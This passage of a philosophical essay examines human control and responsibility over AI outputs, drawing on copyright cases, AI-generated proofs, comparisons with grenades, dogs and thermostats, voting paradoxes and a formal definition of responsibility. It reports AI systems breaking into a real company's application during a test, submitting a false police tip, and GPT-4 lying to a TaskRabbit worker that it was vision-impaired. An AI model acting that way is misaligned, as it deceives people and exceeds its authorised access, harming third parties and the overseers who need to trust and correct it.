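The court had not ruled as of July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). Even a clear ruling might have little bearing on newer systems. The Office notes in its filing that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. Allen could only accept or reject a whole picture, and nothing in the record suggests that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. The Office has registered *Rose Enigma*, an image the artist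 Kris Kashtanova made by giving an AI system a hand-drawn illustration along with prompts. The registration covers the parts of the drawing that remain visible in the output, including the outline of a mask and the placement of four leaves. Users gain control when they can supply details they have already decided on, or correct one detail and keep the rest.

### Learning to use an unpredictable tool

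In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave offers a more general defence of users like Allen. He imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. The results often surprise the painter at first, but the painter gradually learns which instructions lead to which results, until the robot is a tool like any other. A bystander without this knowledge still thinks the robot made the picture. Holtgrave concludes that people tend to treat a machine as an agent when they don't know how to use it. He does not think chance changes this, because someone can throw dice and intend a random result. The user also does not need to understand the machinery, just as a photographer does not need to know the physics of a camera.

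This kind of learning requires users to notice when the machine has gone wrong, and *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that users of AI often can't. Radiologists learn the signs that an MRI scan is failing, such as a patient not holding their breath for long enough. Most AI systems give no comparable signal, and they can be badly wrong with high confidence. Allen could see at a glance whether he liked a picture, but a doctor may need another test to tell whether a suggested diagnosis is right. Practice could therefore make a doctor more confident in her system without giving her much of the mastery an illustrator could gain.

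### Proofs that a model found

In mathematics, people can often check an answer that they could not have found. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the smallest total weight, such as length. Their algorithm finds one without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

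In copyright terms, this is nearly the reverse of Allen's case, because the model supplied the ideas and people worked on how to express them. The three researchers had little control over how the proof works, but they decided whether to publish it under their names. They had a better basis for that decision than someone choosing a picture by taste, because a person who has verified a proof knows why it is correct.

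STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has written this kind of control into its rules. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

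The committee wants evidence that a human being understands the result, even if that understanding came after the model produced it. It is not trying to find out who had the ideas. The video is imperfect evidence, since an author could read out an explanation that a model wrote. Live questions would be a better test, but the reviewers may not have time for them. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, and the two previous editions had drawn about 800.

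### When the output is an action

Allen could throw away a picture, and the three researchers could have kept a faulty proof to themselves. People who use agents often can't reject the output before it has an effect. The user states a goal, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model then proposes the next action. By the time the user looks, the agent may already have sent a message or filled in a form. She can have it ask for approval before risky steps, but this helps only if she reads the requests.

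In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that models taking part in simulated hacking exercises had broken into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a model that could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's internet-facing application. Anthropic says that no model deliberately tried to escape its test environment. People had set the goal, but nobody had chosen the route the model took to it. During part of its run, the same model stopped its attack when it found itself in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, but the testers did not control that either.

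In October the company reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and other press reports, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

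It seems that no person controlled this output in the way a liar controls a lie. Nobody decided that the police should receive the tip, and nobody appears to have read it before it was sent. On the usual view, the model is not a moral agent. But whoever gave the agent live internet access could have withheld it, which would have kept the tip from reaching the police. Under Fischer's test, that is enough for guidance control over whether the agent could send anything. Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so this option was available.

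Whether anyone deserves blame for the tip depends on what they should have foreseen. Hardly anyone would have predicted a false lead in a murder case. That an agent with web access might submit something unwanted to a real site is a much more obvious risk, and by Fischer and Tognazzini's standard that may be enough. The delay is easier to judge. Staff may have had no chance to stop the tip once the agent was running, but for two months afterwards they could have looked at what it had done and told the police. (Whether an agent like this extends its user's will or replaces it is a separate dispute.)

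### Less credit than blame

Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that a user deserves less credit for a good output than blame for an equally bad one. Credit usually depends on skill and effort, and a user who gets a fine essay from a one-line prompt has contributed little of either. But she can deserve blame without them if she is careless, for example by publishing false medical advice without checking it.

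In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced a beneficial or harmful text. The person had used an ordinary language model, a model fine-tuned on their own earlier writing, or no AI. Participants generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model than to users of the ordinary one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants. British participants blamed users of either model more than people who had used no AI.

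This fits the proposed asymmetry, since credit rose when more of the output could be traced to the user's own work, while blame mostly stayed the same. But this is evidence about what people believe, and they could be wrong. The best reason to think they are right is that users often earn credit for shaping an output and blame for a different act, releasing it. Khanna, Putterman and Song claimed no credit for the main ideas in their paper, but they would have been responsible for posting it if the proof had been wrong. Allen may never count as the author of his picture, but if it had shown a real person in a degrading scene, he would have been responsible for entering it in a competition. Newspaper editors have long been responsible in the same way for printing libels that someone else wrote.

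The argument is weaker when a user has no real chance to review the output. A doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis may have had no sign that it was wrong, and someone who deploys an AI agent may see what it did only after the damage is done. Blame then has to rest on the earlier decision to rely on the system. Whether that decision was careless depends on what the user knew about how often and how badly such systems fail.

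## Whether AI differs from earlier technologies in kind or in degree

Long before computers, people relied on things they could not fully predict, such as dogs, mines and medicines that nobody could explain. AI differs from these in kind if it has a feature that affects control and is new to technology, and only in degree if it has more of what they already had. If the difference is in degree, people can probably extend existing rules for dangerous machines and animals to cover AI. If it is in kind, those rules may depend on something that no longer holds, as Matthias's account of ordinary machines depends on a manual.

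### Five questions

The table compares a large language model with five older technologies. The thermostat and the autopilot are conventional ones, which do not learn.

| | Who fixed the rule it follows? | Can people read the rule? | Can people bound its effects in advance? | Does it change after release? | Can a person step in in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Its designers, and the user who sets the temperature | Yes | Yes, by the power of the heating | No, apart from wear | Usually |
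| Landmine | Its designers | Yes | In space, but not in time | No, apart from decay | Only by clearing it first |
| Fragmentation grenade | Its designers | Yes | Yes, within a radius | No | Not after the throw |
| Aircraft autopilot | Its engineers, and the pilot who enters the settings | Yes, with training | Mostly | Only through updates | Usually, but sometimes within seconds |
| Trained dog | Breeders and trainers, but only in part | No | Partly, with a lead or a fence | Yes, it keeps learning | Often, if it is near and obedient |
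| Language model | Nobody directly; training produced it from data people chose | Only in small part | Mainly by limiting what it can reach | Usually not, until the developer updates it | Yes, if someone checks the output first; often not, if it acts |

Some of the features that people find most alarming in AI also exist in older technologies. Nobody can call back a thrown grenade. A landmine explodes without anyone watching or choosing the victim, and it can kill a farmer decades after the war in which soldiers laid it. But the mine's behavior is well understood. It explodes when something presses on it hard enough, and its designers decided how hard. So a person can have almost no control over an event while knowing exactly the rule that produced it.

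The autopilot is more like AI because it does a complicated job for hours without help. But engineers chose every quantity it responds to, such as height, heading and airspeed, and how strongly it responds to each. If a faulty sensor makes it put the nose down at the wrong moment, investigators can work out why from the design. In the first two columns of the table, the language model differs from the other machines and resembles only the dog, because nobody wrote its rule and nobody can read much of it.

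### Considerations that nobody supplied

The main philosophical argument for a difference in kind starts from those two columns. An ordinary machine can surprise its owner, but it acts on considerations that a person built into it, whereas a learning system can act on considerations that nobody gave it and weigh them in a way that nobody chose. Matthias's history of programming leads to the same conclusion. The lender in the earlier example chose the two features in her formula, but not their weights. In a large network, people may not choose the features either. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely on surgeons' ink.

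This threatens moral control in particular, because whether a consideration should count is often a moral question. A lender, for example, may count missed payments against an applicant but not her sex. To have moral control over a decision, people must be able to accept or reject the considerations behind it, and they cannot reject one they have not identified. If a system's outputs depend on considerations that nobody can identify, nobody seems to have full moral control over those outputs, even if they are usually good.

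The argument may not distinguish AI from earlier practice. Banks relied on the hunches of experienced loan officers long before they had computers, and an officer cannot always say what put her off an applicant. A defender can answer that the officer is a moral agent. She can ask herself whether prejudice lay behind her hunch, and her employer can ask her too. When software replaces her, no person who made the decision is left to examine their own reasons. That is a good answer, but it implies that what is new is the absence of such a person, not the use of unstated considerations.

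The argument also depends on how much people can find out about what drives a system's output. Wang and colleagues identified features inside GPT-4o that drove its misbehaviour, and weakened them. As such methods improve, fewer considerations will stay hidden, so this supposed difference in kind may gradually shrink.

Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, argues on other grounds that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies. He draws on postphenomenology, a school of philosophy that studies how technologies come between people and the world. In one of its stock examples, a blind man feels the ground at the tip of his cane rather than the cane in his palm, so the cane works as an extension of his body. Vacura orders technologies by how far they work this way. Hammers extend the limbs, levers and pulleys redirect force, and engines add power from another source. A skilled crane operator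 still attends to the load rather than the levers. An industrial robot runs by itself, but a person planned each of its movements.

He thinks the idea of an instrument does not fit neural networks. They have too many connections for anyone to inspect, and nobody can fully reconstruct why an input led to an output. They generate outputs by an internal logic that the user cannot access, rather than simply passing on what she intended. In most uses, such as conversation, she will notice that something other than herself is at work.

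This is a good description of what using a chatbot is like, but whether a thing feels like part of oneself is a poor guide to whether one controls it. Someone who throws a grenade doesn't feel its fragments as part of her arm, yet she may still control where it goes off. Vacura allows that a neural network can become an extension of its user if it anticipates her intentions and corrects her movements to match. She might then feel entirely in charge while the network acted on considerations she knew nothing about. Those considerations matter more to the question of control than her feeling does.

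### Wind and scattering fragments

Wood (2026) argues that unpredictability does not remove control. A man who fires blindly into the air does not control where each bullet lands, but he controls his weapon and uses it with gross negligence. If being unable to direct the bullets meant he lacked meaningful control, then a careful marksman would lack it in wind too, and control would require "sunny skies and fair weather", which Wood considers absurd. People who plant anti-tank mines or fire long-range artillery also act without knowing exactly what will happen, and Wood does not think this makes such weapons inherently wrong to use.

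Wood's fullest example is a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier cannot predict how the fragments will scatter, and civilians may be inside. Wood says that even if the grenade hurts civilians, the soldier still controlled it. Someone who chooses a risky tool gives up control of outcomes, which people never fully have, but still controls the tool.

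The fragments are a good example of randomness within known bounds. Suppose that a grenade throws 1,000 fragments evenly in all directions, and that a bystander presents an area of half a square metre. At a distance of r metres, the fragments spread over a sphere of area 4πr², so the expected number of hits is

1,000 × 0.5 ÷ (4πr²)

At 10 metres this is about 0.40, which gives the bystander a 33 per cent chance of being hit at least once. At 20 metres it is about 0.10, and the chance falls to 9 per cent. Real fragments slow down and fall, so the risk would drop faster. The thrower doesn't know where any one fragment will go, but she knows roughly how much distance matters and can use this to decide whether to throw.

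Compare a system that flags benefit claims as fraudulent. In tests on 10,000 past claims, it wrongly flags 1 per cent. If those errors fell at random, officials could treat them like fragments. In a batch of 100 claims they would expect one error, and the chance of more than five would be about 1 in 1,900. But suppose the system wrongly flags exactly those honest claimants who share an address with another claimant, and nobody knows this. If q is the share of claimants in that position, then

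error rate = q × 100% + (1 − q) × 0% = q

In the test data q was 1 per cent, but in a district full of hostels it might be 40 per cent, and the error rate would then be 40 per cent too. Testing another 10,000 claims like the first set would only confirm the low error rate. The officials do not know that addresses matter, so they cannot do what the thrower does when she steps back.

Nobody can predict a single result in either case, so Wood is right that this unpredictability alone does not remove control. His weapons examples show that people can control a risky process when they know what the risk depends on, but not that they can control it without that knowledge, which Wood does not really claim. He requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and his positive account relies on their setting limits in advance. The officials would meet his requirement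 as soon as they learned about the addresses. An unknown consideration is therefore a gap in what people know at a given time, and people tend to have many more such gaps about AI systems than about grenades.

Wood's thermostat example shows the same limit. He sets the thermostat in his office to 72°F and says he controls the temperature through it, although it has no information about his reasons. He then imagines a smarter one that uses machine learning to estimate how warm he feels. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room. This is bad for a visiting colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous. Wood says he was still in control and simply forgot about his colleague.

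That seems right as he tells it, because he knew what the thermostat responded to. If it had instead learned to cool the room whenever a second person came in, because he usually felt warmer in company, he could have remembered his colleague and still had no warning. In a footnote, Wood also excludes systems that keep learning while in use, because his argument assumes that people keep ultimate control of the program. If the smart thermostat improves itself in his office, it seems to be such a system. His argument would then apply better to a language model with fixed weights than to his own example.

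### Pressing the start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, locates human control at the moment someone starts the machine. He begins with a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 sought help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with impaired vision. The testers had given it suggestions, but nobody had told it to tell that lie.

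To work out whose act such a lie is, Calderonio imagines a fully automated car factory. An operator presses a start button and the robots build a car. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and build a working car that nobody designed. He grants that it may be too much to hold the operator entirely responsible for a harmful result, since she could not have foreseen or controlled the change. But he denies that the robots decided anything, because they ran a program that allowed them to adapt and would have done nothing if she had not pressed the button.

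Calderonio argues that an AI system, unlike a person, will always need someone to start it and give it an input. He answers the objection that people respond to outside triggers too by pointing to a sleeper woken by an alarm clock, who can stay in bed and would eventually do something even with no alarm. He also rejects the comparison with children, whose parents stop being responsible for them as they grow up, because children, unlike AI systems, come to act on their own. He concludes that the control relation between people and AI remains however capable the system becomes. He applies this to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander could have left it switched off and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

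This is a reasonable basis for blaming the commander for activating the weapon. By Fischer's test, he had guidance control over whether it killed anyone, provided that nobody would have died without it. But the start button gave him very little control over whom it killed. Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics (the study of regulation and feedback), explains why. A controller needs enough different responses to deal with the different things that can happen. An operator who can only press or not press a button can bring about at most two results in any given situation. If the robots could deal with the missing part in a thousand ways, she chooses between no car and one of a thousand possible cars, without knowing which.

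Calderonio's claim that control persists after activation also fits his own example badly. He stipulates that the robots cannot stop until they finish the car or fail. Another press is needed before the next car, but that gives the operator no control over the current one. Still, he identifies a real continuity between AI and earlier technologies. Every computer program needs something to start it, and so does a bomb with a fuse. He expects this to narrow the responsibility gap, though perhaps not to close it.

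### Tools, proxies and older losses of control

Others argue that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because it is a tool. Margaryan's *AI is not an agent* (2025) responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told an interviewer that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan answers that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself, which machines currently cannot do. She wants AI to remain an advanced tool that serves purposes people have set.

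Even if she is right that AI is not an agent, it does not follow that people control it. An avalanche is not an agent either, and nobody controls it. She and Harari also leave out things that do not fit either description well, such as a guide dog, which has some agency but is not answerable for what it does.

Ober and Tasioulas (2024) develop the tool view further in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*. They argue that people should first decide, through moral deliberation, which ends are worth pursuing and by what means, and only then bring in AI as an "intelligent tool". Existing systems can pursue a goal but cannot judge whether it is worth pursuing, so people should not hand that question over to them. Ober and Tasioulas also acknowledge that these systems produce outcomes their designers and users can neither predict nor fully control. They cite the thirty-seventh move that the program AlphaGo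 played in a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which commentators said no human player would have made.

Ober and Tasioulas's view mainly concerns how people ought to use AI, and it is compatible with people having much less control over AI than over a hammer. They also limit their view to systems without human-like reason. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people were by nature living tools, and Ober and Tasioulas warn that anyone who built a machine with human reason and used it as a tool would repeat his mistake.

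Amigud (2024), in *The Age of the Intelligent Machine*, holds that learning machines belong in a separate category, but also that technology will always remain a proxy for human interests. A classical machine has a finite repertoire and acts only on instructions, while a learning machine can find its own way to a goal. But somebody still made the learning machine for a purpose, and somebody owns it. Amigud compares the development of technology to a ball falling through a Galton board, whose pins knock it left or right at random. Nobody knows where the ball will land, but gravity makes it certain to fall, and in Amigud's comparison society is the force that plays this role for technology.

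A Galton board is another case of randomness within known bounds. With ten rows of pins, the ball has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the far right, and it cannot leave the board. Amigud may be right that business interests pull AI as a whole in a predictable direction, but that does not limit what a particular system will do on a particular day. Air Canada's chatbot was a proxy for the airline's interests, yet it offered a customer a discount that was against company policy and that the airline did not want.

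The chatbot is one of many examples in Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- Their system must sense what is happening, decide on a response and carry it out.
- It must have enough capacity to deal with disturbances.
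- Its parts must work towards compatible goals.

People can lose control by failing at any of these. A thermostat, for example, fails if the heating is too weak for a blizzard or if it measures the temperature only once a year. The researchers conclude that people can lose control through AI far simpler than the superintelligence that writers on the subject usually worry about, and that such losses have been possible for a long time.

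This is good evidence against the view that only very advanced AI can cause loss of control. It is weaker evidence that AI brings nothing new, because the definition is so broad. Someone whose boiler is too weak to heat her house has lost control in this sense, even though she knows why she is cold. The officials who wrongly flagged claimants do not know why their system fails, or even that it does. Chin and colleagues ask whether people get what they want, but not whether they understand what is stopping them.

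Their idea that people have control at different levels is more useful here. A shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep. The designers of Matthias's cancer detector had the same kind of control over its errors.

### The trained dog

The shepherd's dog is harder to reconcile with any claim that AI is unique. It acts on smells, sounds and memories that the shepherd can't perceive. Neither she nor its breeder chose how it weighs them, and she can't inspect how it does so. She trains it with rewards, but it may learn something other than what she meant to teach, and it keeps learning after she has finished training it.

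Vacura accepts the comparison and, following the philosopher John Sullins, writes that neural networks are tools in the same sense as dogs, since people train both for their own purposes and cannot fully predict either. This weakens his claim that neural networks begin a new stage in the history of technology, because if dogs have the same features, people had such a technology thousands of years before the steam engine.

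A contributor to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that dogs and machines differ in the relevant way, because a dog has dispositions before anyone intervenes, whereas a machine's behaviour is the direct product of human engineering. This is true of an autopilot but only partly true of a language model. People set up the whole process that produced GPT-4o's broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code, but they did not plan the misbehaviour or know how to produce it another way. The objection does leave developers with less excuse than dog owners, since nothing in the model existed before people began work on it.

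According to a University of Bergen summary, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio agree that robots and animals can both be trained and can both help or harm people, but object that animals suffer and robots do not. Their objection concerns moral status and legal liability, but the difference also affects control. A developer can run a model through a million unpleasant situations, copy it, alter the copy and delete it. Doing anything comparable to a dog would be cruel or impossible. The developer can also look inside the model and change it directly. In these respects people can have more control over AI than over dogs.

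In other respects they have less. A dog's body limits the damage it can do, and people know from long experience what tends to frighten or provoke it. A language model can do many kinds of work, so there are more kinds of mistake to anticipate. It can also run in thousands of copies that share every fault. Suppose that each of 10,000 dogs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of biting someone on a given day, independently of the others. There will be ten bites a day on average, and rarely more than twenty. Now suppose that 10,000 copies of a model share a fault, and that on one day in a thousand some event sets it off in all of them. The average is again ten failures a day, but all 10,000 happen on the same day, which is much harder for a town to prepare for than ten bites a day.

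AI differs in kind from earlier machines, whose rules people wrote and could read, but not from everything people had used before. Even manufactured products offer partial precedents. Chemists sold aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it worked. AI differs from a dog in degree, though some of the differences are large enough to matter more than a difference in kind would. People have long held owners responsible for dogs they could not fully predict, which suggests that someone can be responsible for a thing even when no one can read the considerations behind its behavior. But an AI system is harder to supervise than a single dog, whose owner can usually see what it is doing.

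### Marx's alienation and Winner's autonomous technology

The idea that people can lose control of what they make is much older than AI. In manuscripts from 1844, Karl Marx argued that a worker under capitalism faces the product of her labour as an alien power. She makes it, but it belongs to her employer, whose wealth and hold over her grow with everything she produces. Marx thought that wage labour also estranged workers from the work itself, from their own human capacities and from one another.

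Amigud thinks that AI takes this further. Factory owners bought a worker's time but had no access to her thoughts, whereas the owners of AI extract value from whatever people write, draw or say. This part of Marx's idea applies to AI. A company may train a model on an illustrator's pictures and then sell images that compete with hers. She has helped to make the model that weakens her position, and she has no say in how its owners use it.

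The rest fits less well, because Marx's worker loses control to whoever owns the product, and she may understand a loom better than its owner does. The alienation of control that training produces affects owners too. The lender owned her formula outright but did not choose the score it gave an applicant with no steady job. If the illustrator and her colleagues took over the AI company, they could decide what it sold and who profited, but the weights would be just as hard to read.

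In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the belief that technology has escaped human control and follows its own course. He was interested in how large technical systems come to require things, such as fuel, roads and trained staff, that people then feel bound to supply. He did not think that machines had acquired wills. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, an important influence on Winner, had made stronger claims about the autonomy of technology. Amigud rejects those claims, arguing that somebody always builds a technology to serve an interest.

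Winner's version does not conflict with Amigud's point, because people can pursue their own interests at every step and still produce an outcome none of them chose. It explains little about why a model produced one sentence rather than another, and it applies to cars and electricity as much as to AI. It fits best where organisations rearrange themselves around AI systems. Suppose an employer buys software that scores recorded interviews. Managers begin to value what the software can measure, applicants rehearse for it, and the vendor trains the next version on the people the employer hired. Together, their choices set a standard for a good employee that nobody decided on.

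## Taking part in a system without controlling it

Thousands of people may have helped to cause a single output of an AI system. Some labelled training examples, others rated the system's answers, and perhaps one person clicked a button to release the output. But they differ greatly in what they could see and what they could have changed.

### Who does what

| Job | What the person causes | What she can usually know | What she can change |
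|---|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | The label on a training example | The example and the labelling instructions | That label |
| Rater | One recorded preference between responses | The responses, but not what training will make of her choice | That preference |
| Remote operator | A machine's movements while she steers it | What its cameras and sensors send her | Its next movements, sometimes after a delay |
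| Reviewer | The release of one output | The output, and any evidence she has time to check | Whether it goes out, and sometimes its content |
| Supervisor | The system's continued running | Alarms, samples and overall figures | Whether it runs, and often how |

In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, labellers and raters are enablers, because they finish their work before the system makes any particular decision. Reviewers and remote operators are operators. A supervisor can be either, depending on whether she intervenes in particular decisions or only arranges staff and settings.

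A labeller who draws boxes around pedestrians in street photographs may not know whether her boxes will train a car or a weapon. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) argues that people are responsible for what an AI system does only to the extent that they designed it, authorised its use, or put its decisions into effect as a "knowing, willing, and uncoerced operator". The labeller hardly fits any of these roles. A reviewer seems to fit the last one, but it is not obvious how much she must know to count as a knowing operator.

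### Three judges and a verdict

Participants may lack control over a decision even when they know everything relevant and take a full part in it, because together they can produce a result that most of them reject. The standard example, which *Paradoxes* takes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, involves three judges in a contract case. The defendant is liable if he had a duty not to do something and did it anyway.

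| | Was there a duty? | Did he breach it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the verdict itself, the defendant wins by two to one. If they vote on duty and breach separately, he loses both votes, and the law then requires the court to find him liable. Judges 2 and 3 both think that verdict is wrong, even though they heard the case and their votes counted as much as anyone's.

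Either of them could have prevented the verdict, though. If Judge 2 had voted "no" on duty, only Judge 1 would have found a duty, and the defendant would have won. But Judge 2 believes there was a duty, so she would have had to misreport her opinion. She would also have had to guess how her colleagues would vote. She has causal control over the verdict, but she can't use it while doing her job honestly.

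In a larger court, a judge may not even be able to change the verdict by switching her vote. Suppose there are nine judges, and liability requires a duty, a breach of that duty, and damage caused by the breach. Three judges reject duty, three reject breach, and three reject damage, but each accepts the other two points. Every point passes six to three, so the court finds the defendant liable although all nine judges think he is not. If one judge switches her vote on a point, it still passes five to four.

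List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is not limited to majority voting, and they discuss the theorem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004). Roughly, no procedure can give consistent answers in every case if it must accept any consistent opinions the members may hold, treat all members alike, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. A court that wants to be consistent therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions, for example by deriving its verdict from the votes on duty and breach instead of asking the judges about liability.

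List and Pettit conclude that a group's opinions cannot simply be read off from its members' opinions question by question. They use this to argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right and may bear responsibility that their members do not. List's example of such a shortfall is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody ended up with legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm. (That disaster did not require a voting paradox. Many people doing their jobs a little badly can be enough.)

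Hindriks (2009), in *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, finds the argument from votes to group responsibility inconclusive because it pays too little attention to how people evaluate individual responsibility, particularly when someone has misjudged the reasons that bear on a decision. For example, if the defendant really had no duty, Judge 2 made a mistake that helped to condemn him, and she may be responsible for it even though she opposed the verdict. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test and concludes that the puzzle is about how to design institutions and does not show that groups have minds.

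Whether people in a system control it does not depend on whether groups have minds. In the nine-judge case, whoever decided that the court should vote point by point had more influence over the verdict than any single judge.

### From courts to human-machine systems

List thinks the comparison with AI holds only in part. People make up a court, so their opinions and the court's procedure together determine its verdict. But people usually influence an AI system only from outside, much as parents influence a child who grows up to make her own decisions. List has no theorem for AI like the one for groups, but he does not think he needs one, since there was little reason to suppose that designers' opinions determine a system's outputs in the first place.

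He sets aside hybrid systems, such as drones with remote pilots, which are the ones where people take part while the system runs. The voting problem arises in them too. Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant's identity is genuine and her income is high enough, and that two employees and a model vote on each point. The model votes yes on both. One employee accepts only the identity, and the other accepts only the income. Both points pass two to one, so the loan is approved, although both employees would have refused it. It makes no difference whether the model really has opinions, because the procedure only counts votes.

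Whether such a mixed group could itself deserve blame is an open question. The philosopher David Storrs-Fox gave a talk on this question at the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*.

### A reviewer who approves almost everything

A reviewer who works alone cannot be outvoted, so she may seem to be in a much stronger position. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and nothing goes out unless she clicks "approve". She approves 97 of the wrong outputs and 891 of the 900 right ones. (These numbers are invented; how well real reviewers do is a separate question.)

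She has released 97 + 891 = 988 outputs, and the share that are wrong is

97 ÷ 988 ≈ 9.8%

Without her, the error rate would have been 10 per cent. She stopped twelve outputs, nine of which were fine. Yet each of the 97 errors needed her click to leave the system, so any she refused would have stayed inside.

If the reviewer had approved the same number of outputs at random, 10 per cent of them would have been wrong on average, so her judgement lowered the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. If she had caught 80 of the wrong outputs and still approved 891 right ones, 20 of the 911 outputs she released would have been wrong, or 2.2 per cent. She has the same power to stop any given output in both cases.

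The figures do not show why she did so badly, so an employer who sees only the 9.8 per cent cannot tell whether she was careless or had an impossible job. Perhaps the errors were obvious and she was not looking, in which case she had moral control over the outputs and neglected to use it. Or perhaps nothing on her screen distinguished a wrong output from a right one. She would then fail the part of Fischer's test that concerns receptivity to reasons, at least for individual outputs, because she could not see the reasons for refusing them.

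### Beckers's definition of responsibility

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a formal definition that makes it possible to be more exact about what the reviewer's click amounts to. An agent who performs A = a is responsible for the outcome O = o if two conditions hold:

1. **Causal condition.** A = a causes O = o in the situation (M, u).
2. **Epistemic condition.** There is an alternative action a′ for which either
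   - Pr(O = o | A ← a) > Pr(O = o | A ← a′), or
   - these two probabilities are equal, and Pr(A = a causes O = o) > Pr(A = a′ causes O = o).

A stands for the agent's choice, a for what she actually did and a′ for something else she could have done. O stands for the outcome, and o for how it turned out. M is a causal model, a set of equations describing how each thing depends on others, and u gives the background conditions. Pr is the probability the agent assigned before acting. The arrow in A ← a means the probability is worked out by supposing that she performs a.

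Beckers also defines "causes". Roughly, an action causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of facts that together guarantee the outcome and would not guarantee it without the action. The action may lead to the outcome through several such steps. There must also be an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome by the same path.

People can be responsible for a result that none of them could have prevented alone. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each shot counts as a cause because it was enough by itself. If each assassin was certain that the other would fire, neither believed that holding fire would make the death less likely. But each could have avoided being a cause of the death, so both are responsible. Similarly, a reviewer cannot excuse herself by saying that a colleague would have approved the output anyway.

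The probability of the outcome comes first in the definition because trying not to be the cause can make the outcome more likely. In another of Beckers's examples, a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an accomplice will throw a switch that sets off a bomb. He throws a second switch, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, this also lowers the chance that his own choice will be a cause of the explosion, from 60 to 40 per cent. Beckers does not excuse him for that, and it would be absurd to do so.

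For the reviewer, let A be 1 if she approves an output and 0 if she refuses it, let W be 1 if the output is wrong, and let O be 1 if a wrong output goes out. Then

O = A × W

When she approves a wrong output, A = 1 and W = 1 together guarantee that O = 1, and W = 1 alone does not. So her click is a cause of all 97 releases. Suppose she also knows her own record. When she is about to approve an output, she then thinks it has a 9.8 per cent chance of being wrong, and

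Pr(O = 1 | A ← 1) = 0.098 > Pr(O = 1 | A ← 0) = 0

Both conditions hold, so she is responsible for all 97 errors.

Beckers softens this with a degree of responsibility, which is how much the action raised the probability of the outcome, plus a weight α times how much it raised the probability of being a cause. Both increases are 0.098 here, so the reviewer's degree is 0.098(1 + α). Someone who approved an output she knew to be wrong would score 1 + α, about ten times as much. The better reviewer, whose approved outputs are wrong 2.2 per cent of the time, would score 0.022(1 + α) for each error she missed. This ranking seems sensible.

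The definition gives a stranger result for a reviewer who is convinced that the system never makes mistakes. She believes there is no chance of releasing an error whatever she does, so she is not responsible for any error she releases. Beckers's definition uses the agent's actual beliefs, not the ones she ought to have had, so it would also excuse the gym employee who threw away the treadmill's operating booklet. Under this definition, an employer could reduce its reviewers' responsibility by convincing them that the system is perfect.

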